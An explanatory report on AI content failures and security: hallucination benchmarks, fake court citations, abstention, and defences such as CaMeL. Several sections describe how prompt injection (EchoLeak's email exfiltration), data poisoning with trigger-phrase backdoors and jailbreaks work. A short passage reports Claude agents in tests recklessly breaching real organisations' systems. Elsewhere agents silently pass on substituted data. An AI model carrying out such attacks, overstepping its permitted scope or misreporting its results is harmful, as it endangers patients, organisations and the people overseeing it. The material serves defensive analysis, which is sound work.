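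Developers refine a base model partly to stop it from asserting falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models work against this. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", whereas a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right would earn 0.1 points on average. The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit, but might still score "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors.

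*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published by the same researchers in *Nature* in April 2026, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6 percent right and GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent, so o4-mini ranks first on accuracy. But o4-mini got 76.8 percent wrong, compared with 20.8 percent for GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most of the questions.

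The researchers propose to charge for wrong answers and state the price in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence that the tester wants. At *t* = 0.75, the cost is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, a slip that the *Nature* version corrects.) A model with probability *p* of being right can then expect to score:

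*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

The average score is positive only if *p* is above 0.75. At 60 percent confidence, an answer loses 0.6 points on average, and at 90 percent it gains 0.6. A hospital might set *t* at 0.9 for drug doses, so that a wrong answer would lose 9 points.

When the researchers stated an equivalent rule in the SimpleQA questions, four leading models abstained more often as the threshold rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer, all four scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by never answering. Stating the penalty doesn't help much if a model overestimates its chance of being right.

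### Objections to the theory

The researchers acknowledge that the floor for once-seen facts can't explain why models are notorious for inventing references. People mention published books and articles many times, on web pages, in CVs and in other articles, so few references should appear only once in the training text. The *Nature* article suggests that models may represent such facts badly. Invented court cases look like the same problem, since later judgments cite important cases repeatedly.

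*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that models also reproduce common human misconceptions, so some false answers aren't guesses. A model trained on text that repeats a myth many times may state it with high confidence, and a penalty for uncertain answers wouldn't prevent that.

The claim about tests is harder to prove than the formula. The *Nature* experiment shows that a method for reducing fabrication lowers accuracy scores, but it doesn't show that those scores caused the models to guess. GPT-5-mini is some evidence against a strong version of the claim, because OpenAI released it even though it scored below its predecessor on accuracy. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) looks for the cause in the mechanism inside the model that leads it to answer or abstain. This could fit with the incentive theory, since test scores might explain why training favours answering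 over abstaining.

Another objection, which the *Nature* article accepts, is that patients don't begin their questions with a scoring rule. A model could learn to be careful when it sees one and keep guessing when it doesn't. Abstaining more often also doesn't prove that a model is applying the stated threshold, which is the central point of *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a paper on scoring rules in open models.

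### How often models fabricate

Published rates run from zero to about 90 percent, and the same model can appear near both ends. Three tests besides SimpleQA show why. Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience consists of knowledge questions, and Live in the Future reports the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, researchers asked 57 models about 200 nonexistent microbe species and told them they could answer "NA". In *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, 2026), the model searches a long document for a figure that isn't there.

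| Test | Web search or document? | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, February 2026 | Default settings; no search mentioned | Gemini 3 Pro 28%, Claude Opus 4.5 30%, GPT-5 44%, Grok 4 47% of all questions |
| AA-Omniscience, April 2026 | No search mentioned | GPT-5.5: nearly 90% of the questions it didn't get right |
| Invented microbes | No search mentioned | GPT-5-nano 0.5%, GPT-5 2.5%, Grok 4 4%, Llama 3.2 3B 92% |
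| HALC-Bench, August 2026 | Long document supplied | Claude Fable 5 (as an agent) 0%, GPT-5.5 1.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.4%, Claude Opus 4.8 18.6% |

Much of the spread comes from the rates having different denominators. GPT-5.5 got 57 percent of the AA-Omniscience questions right, a record at the time, so its 90 percent rate applies only to the other 43 percent. Its wrong answers made up a little under 39 percent of all questions. On SimpleQA, Gemini 3 Pro got 28 percent of all questions wrong and Claude Opus 4.5 got 30 percent wrong. As shares of the questions each model didn't get right, those figures become about 97 percent for Gemini and 48 percent for Claude. Gemini's share is higher because it almost never admitted that it didn't know.

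The error rate depends just as much on the task. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 44 percent of the SimpleQA questions but was fooled by only 2.5 percent of the invented microbes. The microbe test's instructions allowed "NA" as an answer, and a made-up name may be easier to recognise as unfamiliar than a real but obscure fact. GPT-5.5 performed far better when given a document than when answering from memory. For this reason, the University of Hong Kong's *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, a test of 37 models, scores factual errors separately from departures from the supplied text.

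*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* warns that tests that accept only listed answers may mark correct answers wrong. Test designers also tend to choose hard questions, so these error rates probably overstate how often a model misleads someone who asks about an ordinary subject.

The figures are different for professional tasks. In *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, models analysed the causes of radiotherapy incidents, and experts found fabricated or inaccurate information in 11 percent of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 61 percent for o3. Newer models have replaced both, but the gap between them shows that leading models can't be assumed to be equally reliable.

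### Invented court cases and unreliable news

The harm is best documented in the courts, where judges can check whether a cited case exists and publish what they find. In June 2025, the High Court in London ruled on two sets of fake citations together in *Ayinde v Haringey*. One set came from an £89 million claim against a bank, in which 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The client had researched the law with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on the results. The judges referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that such conduct could lead to contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, a police investigation.

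The problem continued after the warning. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 25 cases in 2026 affected by undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a barrister in a £16 million dispute between oil companies relied on a ruling that an AI had made up. A barrister's wider list of British cases, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 entries in October, though it includes both suspected and confirmed cases.

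Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps the main international database of hallucinations in legal filings. It held 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most involve people representing themselves. They may be unable to afford a lawyer or to easily check what the chatbot tells them.

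New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. There were 117 in the fourth quarter by 23 November, a pace that would give about 200 for the whole quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and doesn't consider the total large. Lawyers may also have become more careful after seeing colleagues punished, and the count doesn't show how much each cause contributed. It also excludes fake citations that no court noticed.

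Errors in news answers reach more people, but their effects are harder to trace. In 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions, according to *News Integrity in AI Assistants* by the EBU, the European association of public broadcasters. DW, a German broadcaster that took part, reports that 45 percent of the answers had at least one significant issue, 31 percent had serious sourcing problems and 20 percent had major factual errors.

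The 20 percent figure is closer to a measure of falsehood than the 45 percent figure that made the headlines, though it also includes outdated information. *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers* (Search Engine Journal) notes that the study tested free versions of the chatbots. All of them have changed since. Broadcasters also compete with chatbots for readers, which gives them a reason to mark strictly. Still, one major error in every five answers would be unacceptable in a newspaper.

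### Unlawful, hateful and synthetic content

Some users want harmful content, such as a racist leaflet, a sexual image of a classmate or a cloned voice, unlike a lawyer who is given a fake case. Teaching the model to recognise when it doesn't know something won't help here, because it is doing what the user asked. Other harm is unintended. If the clinicians who wrote past medical notes took some patients' pain less seriously than others', an assistant trained on those notes might repeat the pattern in its summaries.

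Guo (郭, 2026), in *生成式人工智能的内容安全风险*, a Chinese study of content security, divides the causes into three layers:

- **The model.** Training text from the open web includes false, extreme and prejudiced material. The model favours frequent combinations of words, so it can repeat a common prejudice and drop minority accounts.
- **The application.** A person who types a few keywords only triggers the content. Responsibility becomes blurred between the user, the developer and the platform, and investigators may struggle to trace who made a fake.
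- **The content.** Generated text, images and video are realistic and cheap, and platforms that rank posts by engagement spread the most emotional ones.

The layers fit synthetic media well. In October 2025 a Chinese business circulated a fabricated video of the singer G.E.M. congratulating it on its opening. This required software that could imitate her, someone who felt free to use it, and a platform that carried the result. Guo also warns about the volume of AI-generated content, which Chinese writers call information pollution. According to ChinAI, the news platform Jinri Toutiao blocked more than 930,000 low-quality AI-generated items in 2024. Guo argues from examples like these and doesn't measure how much each layer contributes.

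### Getting models to abstain

To reduce fabrication, the *Nature* researchers had each model answer SimpleQA questions twice, then judge whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the system declined to answer. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44 to 14 percent of questions, while its right answers fell from 49 to 42 percent. Grok 4's wrong answers fell by a similar amount, but its right answers fell further, from 49 to 36 percent. Claude Opus 4.5's wrong answers fell less, from 30 to 20 percent.

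The method works because guesses tend to vary, as the three birthdays did. It will miss an error that the model repeats every time, and it takes at least twice the computing power. It still looks worthwhile for drug doses, since a patient who gets no answer can call a pharmacist.

Instructing a model to abstain takes little effort. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a small test in which such an instruction stopped the older models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from fabricating answers, but also made them decline 10 percent of the questions they should have answered. *I-CALM* (2026) offers the model incentives to abstain, also without changing the model itself. Developers can also reward abstention during training, which doesn't depend on each customer writing a good prompt. Both prompting and training need careful tuning, because patients will return to a less cautious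 chatbot if the assistant declines too often.

The hospital might instead fine-tune the model on the drug list to teach it the missing facts. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on new information reduced fabrication at first and then increased it.

### Retrieval and checking against sources

Retrieval is a better way to supply facts, because the answer no longer depends on what the model has stored. HALC-Bench suggests that several current models rarely invent a figure when they have the document, and *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* (Hacks/Hackers) reports that search tools improve accuracy. Google's own model led that benchmark, so independent confirmation would be useful.

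But search can fail, and a model rewarded for guessing during training may then guess. In November 2026 it emerged that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited a non-existent case to the High Court. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that she had apparently taken the case from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. The chatbots in the news study often omitted citations or gave wrong or misleading ones. Attackers can also plant text in the sources a model retrieves.

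Separate software can catch some of these errors after the model has answered by splitting the answer into claims and comparing each with a source. The easiest check is whether the source exists. Free Law Project, an American charity, offers free tools that compare AI legal work with real court records. The same kind of lookup can reveal that a model has invented a software package.

Checking whether a real source supports a claim is harder than checking whether the source exists. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer whose AI-revised brief contained fabricated quotations. His side's corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Looking up the cases would not have caught these errors, because the cases were real. A person or another model had to read the judgments. The hospital's check is easier because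 software can compare a drug's name, dose and frequency with an entry in a list.

### Filters, labels and watermarks

An output classifier is a second model that scores text or images for categories such as hatred or sexual content and blocks anything that scores above a threshold. It suits material that is recognisable on its face, but does little to catch a false dose, which looks just like a correct one. A stricter threshold blocks more harmful content but also more legitimate answers, so the right setting depends on context. A filter strict enough for a children's game would block a patient's question about a sexually transmitted infection. Jinri Toutiao's 930,000 blocked items show that filtering can operate on a huge scale, but the figure doesn't measure how many items got through or how many the platform blocked by mistake.

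Labels tell people that AI made the content. Guo cites a test in which nearly 48 percent of people failed to spot false headlines written by AI, though the reference is to a blog. A visible label is simple, but anyone can crop it out. A watermark hides a signal in the content itself. For text, software can use a secret key to split the vocabulary in half before each word and nudge the model towards one half. An ordinary 200-word text would contain about 100 words from the favoured halves. If a detector with the key finds 140, the odds of getting that many by chance are below one in a million.

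Rewording the text weakens the watermark's signal, and people who run an open model themselves can leave the watermark out. The larger limitation is that labels and watermarks show where content came from, not whether it is true or harmful. They could have helped viewers of the G.E.M. video, but a patient already knows that the hospital's assistant is a machine, and a "made by AI" label doesn't correct an invented dose.

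### Human review

Courts already rely on human review, since lawyers are supposed to read what they file. In June 2026, Masnick reported in *ai hallucinations* that lawyers for an American campaign group had been caught citing fake cases and then filed a corrected brief containing more fake cases. Fluent text is easy to approve, so reviewers are more likely to catch errors if they compare the answer with a source, as a pharmacist can with a drug list, than if they only reread it.

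Evidence from medicine is limited. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review, found 21 relevant sources, but only five were empirical studies. The rest were reviews, conceptual papers and opinion pieces.

Staff time also limits human review. If the hospital's assistant has 10,000 conversations a day and a pharmacist needs two minutes for each, checking them all would take 333 hours, or about 42 full-time shifts. If only 200 conversations mention a dose, one pharmacist could check those in under seven hours. The hospital would then need software that reliably finds the 200, including those where the model wrote the dose in words.

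## Which failures belong to both kinds?

When somebody plants a wrong drug dose in a document and the hospital's assistant repeats it, an attack has caused a content failure. A model's own mistake can also give an attacker a way in.

### Prompt injection

A line hidden in a referral letter can influence the model much as the system prompt does, because both arrive in the same run of text. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never has to use the assistant, whereas in a direct injection the user types the instruction. Instructions can also be hidden in images. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which such instructions made models worse at spotting malignant lesions.

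The effect depends on the planted instructions and on what the assistant can do. The best-documented case, EchoLeak, involved Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security found that an outsider could steal some of that information by sending an employee a single email.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack worked. The email contained instructions for Copilot, worded as an ordinary business request. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the retrieval step fetched the email along with internal documents, and the model followed the instructions. It put confidential details into its answer in a form that made the employee's software send them to the attacker while displaying the page. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft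 had a classifier to detect injections, a filter to remove outgoing links and a restriction on which addresses the software could contact, but the attack got past all three.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, but "real-world" here means it worked on a commercial product.

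The access check that would prevent the hospital's misdirected record wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, because the employee was allowed to see the files. Checking Copilot's answer for errors wouldn't have helped either, since the stolen details could all have been accurate. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outsiders' text separate from internal documents in the prompt and strictly limiting what the software may load when it displays an answer.

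Prompt injection can also produce dangerous advice without leaking any data. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. They wrote 12 scenarios and ran each one on every model three times with hidden instructions in one of the patient's messages and three times without. The instructions pushed the model towards an unsuitable treatment, sometimes by citing made-up studies. The models recommended that treatment in 102 of the 108 conversations with hidden instructions and 4 of the 108 without.

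The treatments varied a lot in how dangerous they were. In 45 of the attacked conversations, the treatment was red ginseng, for conditions from high blood pressure to bleeding, and all 45 attacks succeeded. The other 63 attacks involved opioids for coughs and minor pain, a toxic drug combination, and, for pregnant women, drugs that cause birth defects. Of these 63 attacks, 57 (90 percent) succeeded.

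In October 2025, Lee and colleagues also got three leading models of the time to recommend thalidomide during pregnancy in 14 of 15 attempts. The test assumed that malicious code in the patient's browser changed her messages before they reached the model. An attacker with that much control could change the answer on her screen directly. The result is therefore better evidence of how models respond to planted text than of how an attacker would probably reach a patient.

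### Why database defences don't carry over

Vassilev and colleagues' comparison with SQL injection is common among security people. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls it dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection has the same kind of fix. The centre published his article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in December 2025.

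Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. A language model does not separate commands from data in this way, because it only predicts the next token from the tokens before it. Developers can train a model to prioritise its instructions, or mark documents as data, but both measures only make an attack less likely to work.

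David C prefers to treat a language model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an outsider can trick into using its greater access on their behalf. Developers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he describes language models as "inherently confusable". The hospital should therefore assume that some prompt injections will succeed and limit the damage in advance.

He recommends that when a model reads somebody's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level, a rule that came out of an online exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While the assistant reads a referral letter from outside, for example, it couldn't open other patients' files, because the letter's author couldn't either. He also advises the hospital to log failed attempts to use tools, since an attacker will probably need several tries. He warns against relying on filters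 for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can keep rewording them. If the hospital can't accept the remaining risk, it may have to do the job without a language model.

David C says a complete fix may never come. A new kind of model could prove him wrong, but a public contest supports his view of current models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Attackers succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

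Even the lowest rate is a problem if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, 139 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success, and that many emails cost almost nothing to send. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent. An attacker learns from failures, and a defender may notice them.

### Separating commands from data

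If a single model can't keep commands and data apart, the software around it may be able to. In 2023 Willison proposed using two models, only one of which reads untrusted text. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how a team at Google DeepMind developed this idea into a system called CaMeL.

Suppose a patient asks the assistant to send her test results to her new doctor, whose email address is in a letter on file. CaMeL would handle the request in four steps:

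1. A privileged model sees the patient's request but none of the documents. It writes a short program: fetch the letter, get the doctor's address from it, fetch the results and send them.
2. A quarantined model reads the letter and returns the address. It has no tools, so it can't obey a line telling it to send files somewhere else.
3. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from. In this case, it records that the address came from a letter that an outsider could have written.
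4. Before sending anything, the software checks a policy. If the address is in the hospital's directory of doctors, the results go out. Otherwise, the assistant asks the patient to confirm.

The last two steps fix a weakness in Willison's original design, where a planted line could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of the doctor's, even though it couldn't add an action to the program.

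*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tests CaMeL on systems in which one agent delegates work to others, using 949 attacks on each of five models. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
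| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may only reflect the particular attacks in the test. Flash Lite completed only 28 percent of the harmless tasks, so its rate may be low because it was too weak to carry out the attackers' instructions.

The few attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited the handover between agents. In one demonstration, the researchers planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. A coordinating agent got the applicants' details from a database agent, then asked a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. CaMeL kept the planted instruction away from the first two agents' privileged models. But the summary carried the instruction into the request to the messaging agent, which treated it all as a trusted command and also emailed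 the details to an outside address. Multi-CaMeL, the researchers' extension, prevents this by passing untrusted text between agents through a separate channel.

This protection makes agents less useful. On a set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most of the failures occurred because the privileged model has to write its plan before the agent reads any documents. If a letter refers to an attached form, an ordinary agent can open the form, but a CaMeL agent can open it only if the plan allowed for that.

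Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without its policy checks, and those checks reduce its usefulness further. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), CaMeL with the checks on blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 attempts at banking tasks, about half as many as with them off. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks.

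Nearly everyone who ran these tests has a stake in the result. Garby and colleagues were presenting their own system, as were the developers of SecureClaw, and Ilia Shumailov, who worked with Peters-Gill, helped create CaMeL. All three sets of results show a substantial loss of usefulness, though the amount varies with the model and settings.

CaMeL also needs more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent on a typical task. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 41 defences, found that 33 need extra computation and that most can't handle tasks in which the agent must decide what to do based on what it reads.

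Somebody also has to write and update CaMeL's policies. Willison worries that people who have to approve too many actions will start approving all of them.

Some designers accept the loss of flexibility from the start. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes work by 11 researchers whose designs deliberately stop agents from taking on arbitrary tasks. Such a design might suit the hospital, whose assistant needs only a short list of actions.

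CaMeL mainly protects an agent's actions. The quarantined model still reads the letter, so a planted line can make it return a false summary, and the patient may still see a wrong dose. Garby and colleagues describe a related limit in a banking task where the user tells the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, but an attacker has replaced the file. Separating commands from data doesn't distinguish a genuine bill from a false one here, because the user has asked the agent to follow the file's instructions. The software can refuse to act on any such file, but this would block genuine bills too.

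### Poisoned training data

Poisoned training data changes the model itself, so the effect continues even if the attacker's text later disappears from the web, whereas an injection works only while the planted text is in the model's context. Poisoning is an integrity failure because someone has influenced the data without authorisation, and it may lead the model to give a false answer to a user with no connection to the attacker.

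In January 2025, Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* how little medical misinformation it takes to poison a model. They used AI to generate false medical articles, substituted these for some of the text in the Pile, a popular public training dataset that includes medical papers, and trained models on the result. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the main finding, that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens (0.001 percent) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8 percent. That replacement took 2,000 articles, and the team had generated 150,000 within 24 hours.

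TechSpot reports that over 7 percent of answers contained incorrect information at this level of poisoning. That figure presumably includes mistakes that an unpoisoned model would also make, so the 4.8 percent increase is a better measure of the attack's effect.

The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a hospital comparing scores would not have detected the poisoning. The researchers altered a dataset, so the summary from NYU Langone, where they work, is misleading when it says they injected misinformation into models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. Llama 2 appears in the study only in an estimate that a similar attack on its 2 trillion training tokens would need 40,000 articles, which would cost less than $100 to generate.

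The team also built a checker that compares medical statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. It caught 91.9 percent of the harmful passages. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* adds that 81.3 percent of the passages the checker flagged were harmful. In ordinary use, where harmful statements would probably be rarer, a larger share of its alarms would be false. The checker should also catch some of a model's accidental errors, because it checks statements regardless of their source.

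A second study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), suggests that the number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share of the data. Anthropic, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase, to make the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

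A hundred poisoned documents didn't work reliably, but 250 worked at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 made up only about 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but the extra text didn't protect it.

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* cites several studies in which 100 to 500 poisoned samples were enough to compromise a model, whatever the size of the dataset. It also describes a hypothetical radiology program that misses early lung cancers after an insider adds about 250 altered images to its training data.

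The 250-document result has important limits, because gibberish is easy to notice and does little harm, and 13 billion parameters is small by commercial standards. The researchers didn't establish whether 250 documents would be enough to affect much larger models or teach a more complicated behaviour.

The result also doesn't mean that 250 articles could make any model say that a vaccine is dangerous. A trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, so no clean document contradicts the poisoned ones. Many accurate articles contradict false claims about vaccines, and an attacker may need more false articles as the dataset grows. The Llama 2 estimate assumes that the attacker does, since it multiplies both the training data and the number of false articles by 20.

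A hospital that fine-tunes a model is exposed to poisoned data at a later stage. Goh and colleagues cite research in which developers were training a model to follow instructions, and 100 poisoned examples were enough to bias its output whenever a trigger phrase appeared. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that GPT-4o scored about the same on standard medical tests after researchers fine-tuned it on poisoned medical data.

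An open model may also arrive poisoned. Goh and colleagues cite work by Anthropic in which backdoors survived the usual safety training, so a hospital can't count on removing one by training the model further. They recommend that suppliers document where their training data came from, and that the hospital's security staff check that documentation and test for backdoors separately from medical accuracy. They also warn that staff may mistake the effects of poisoning for an attack on the running system. The hospital could then spend weeks searching its documents for planted text when the fault is in the model's weights.

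### Jailbreaks

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, such as the patient who wants instructions for forging a prescription. Goh and colleagues list role-play, hypothetical questions and disguised spelling among the common techniques. A jailbreak is an attack in the ordinary sense because the user keeps adapting their approach until a protective measure fails. But if it works, it usually produces only text that the developer wanted the model to withhold.

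The harm from a jailbreak is also harder to assess than the harm from a data theft. A thief who copies the chat logs violates the patients' privacy immediately, whereas instructions for forging a prescription harm nobody until someone uses them. A jailbreak adds little danger if the same instructions are easy to find elsewhere.

A jailbreak can also lead to a loss of confidentiality if the model has something to reveal. Ahmed and colleagues had to jailbreak two of their four commercial models before they could extract text from novels. Goh and colleagues describe a study in which researchers tried to get ten models to disclose their system prompts. A multi-turn conversation that exploited the models' tendency to agree with users raised the average success rate from 17.7 to 86.2 percent.

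Training a model to agree less readily could therefore improve its security as well as its advice. But Lin and colleagues warn that a fix for one weakness can introduce another, so developers need to repeat the earlier attacks after every change.

A jailbreak is more serious when the assistant has tools because, as Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note, it can then lead to an action. If the forger's request reaches an assistant that can issue prescriptions, the hospital may end up with a forged prescription in its own system. Better refusals would help whether or not the assistant has tools, but an assistant that can issue prescriptions also needs a limit on what it can issue.

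### Invented software packages

A fabrication can also create a security hole without anyone attacking the model. Code usually begins by naming the software packages it needs, and a model writing code sometimes names a package that doesn't exist. At first this does little harm, because the installation fails and the programmer notices. But anyone can register an unused name on a public library such as PyPI. If an attacker registers the invented name and uploads malicious code, the next programmer who gets the same suggestion will install that code without seeing an error.

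Spracklen and colleagues measured how often this opportunity arises in *We Have a Package for You!* (2025). They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code in Python and JavaScript, then checked whether the packages existed. The models invented about 440,000 of the 2.23 million package names in the output, or 19.7 percent. The average rate was 5.2 percent for commercial models and 21.7 percent for open ones.

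An attacker also has to guess which names will come up again. The models invented about 205,000 different names, each appearing roughly twice on average. The researchers took prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In those repeats, 43 percent of the names came up every time and 39 percent never came up again. An attacker could find the predictable names by asking a model ordinary programming questions.

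The study measured how often models invent package names, not how often attackers exploit them. The models it tested are now old, and a current coding agent can search a package library before it writes anything, so today's rates are probably lower. But even a low rate could be worth exploiting, because one malicious package may reach many programmers.

Looking up a package exposes a fabricated name only until an attacker registers it, just as an invented court case would pass a lookup if a forger could add it to the court's records. The hospital's programmers therefore need to check who published a package, how long it has existed and whether others use it. A list of approved packages is safer still. The cooldown that PyPI recommends would block a newly registered package, but an attacker can register a name and wait until the cooldown ends.

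Training a coding model to fabricate less also improves security here because it leaves attackers with fewer made-up names to register, even though the training involves no passwords, encryption or access rules.

### Agents that act on mistakes

If a chatbot wrongly tells a patient her appointment is cancelled, she can clear up the confusion with a phone call, but an agent that makes the same mistake may cancel the appointment and give the slot to someone else.

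Peters-Gill and colleagues saw mistakes of this kind in their maintenance tests without any attack. In several runs, one agent couldn't find data for the machine or dates in the request, so it returned data for a similar machine or nearby dates. The agent that had requested the data sometimes continued without detecting the substitution. In the hospital, one agent might look for a June blood test, find only May's and pass that on, and a second agent might then use the old result to change the patient's dose.

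The patient's record would then contain a false entry that no attacker wrote. The agent had permission to write to the record, so a check of its access rights would find nothing wrong. The entry is an integrity failure as well as a content failure because it improperly changes stored data. It looks like any other entry, so a doctor who relies on the record has even less reason to doubt it than a patient has to doubt a chatbot.

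Goh and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the permissions it needs for its task and requiring a person to approve the most serious actions. In their example, an assistant drafts discharge instructions and prepares changes to a patient's medicines, but a clinician has to approve the changes before they enter the record. The approval step works the same way whether a wrong dose came from a hidden instruction, a poisoned model or an ordinary error, so the hospital doesn't have to identify the cause first. Approval depends on the clinician checking the dose, so the screen should show the blood test and its date next to the proposed change, where she can see that the result is a month old.

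In 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems without an outside attacker or any harmful text. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. These were security breaches for the organisations, and preventing more of them requires both isolating the tests better and changing the models' behaviour.

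## How is each kind of risk tested, and do the tests match what goes wrong?

Before the hospital lets patients use its assistant, it needs to test whether an attacker can make the assistant hand over records and how often the assistant gets a drug dose wrong. Both tests could find a 2 percent failure rate, but the hospital should react very differently to each.

### What a 2 percent failure rate means

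Suppose testers send the assistant 2,000 prompt injections and 40 of them work, an attack success rate of 2 percent. At that rate, an attacker who makes 35 independent attempts has about a 51 percent chance of succeeding at least once. With 100 attempts, the chance rises to about 87 percent (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87).

Now suppose pharmacists mark 2,000 answers about doses and find 40 wrong. The error rate is also 2 percent, and the hospital can use the sample size to work out how precise that estimate is. For a rate *p* measured on *n* questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is about 0.31 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent margin of about ±0.6 points, so the true rate probably lies between 1.4 and 2.6 percent. If 200 patients a day ask about a dose, the hospital can expect about four wrong answers a day.

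The formula for repeated tries also applies to wrong doses. Among 100 dose questions, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one answer is wrong. But a wrong dose harms the patient who asked, while one successful injection may let an attacker copy thousands of files, even if the other 99 attempts fail. Unlike patients, attackers also look for inputs that the assistant handles badly, so the average result over a fixed set of attacks may be a poor guide to what a determined person can achieve.

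The average can also hide an attack that always works. If testers try 50 different injections, the overall success rate is 2 percent whether each one works 2 percent of the time or one works every time and the other 49 never work. In the second case, an attacker who finds the working injection can get in whenever they like, so the hospital should ask for the success rate of the most successful attack as well as the average.

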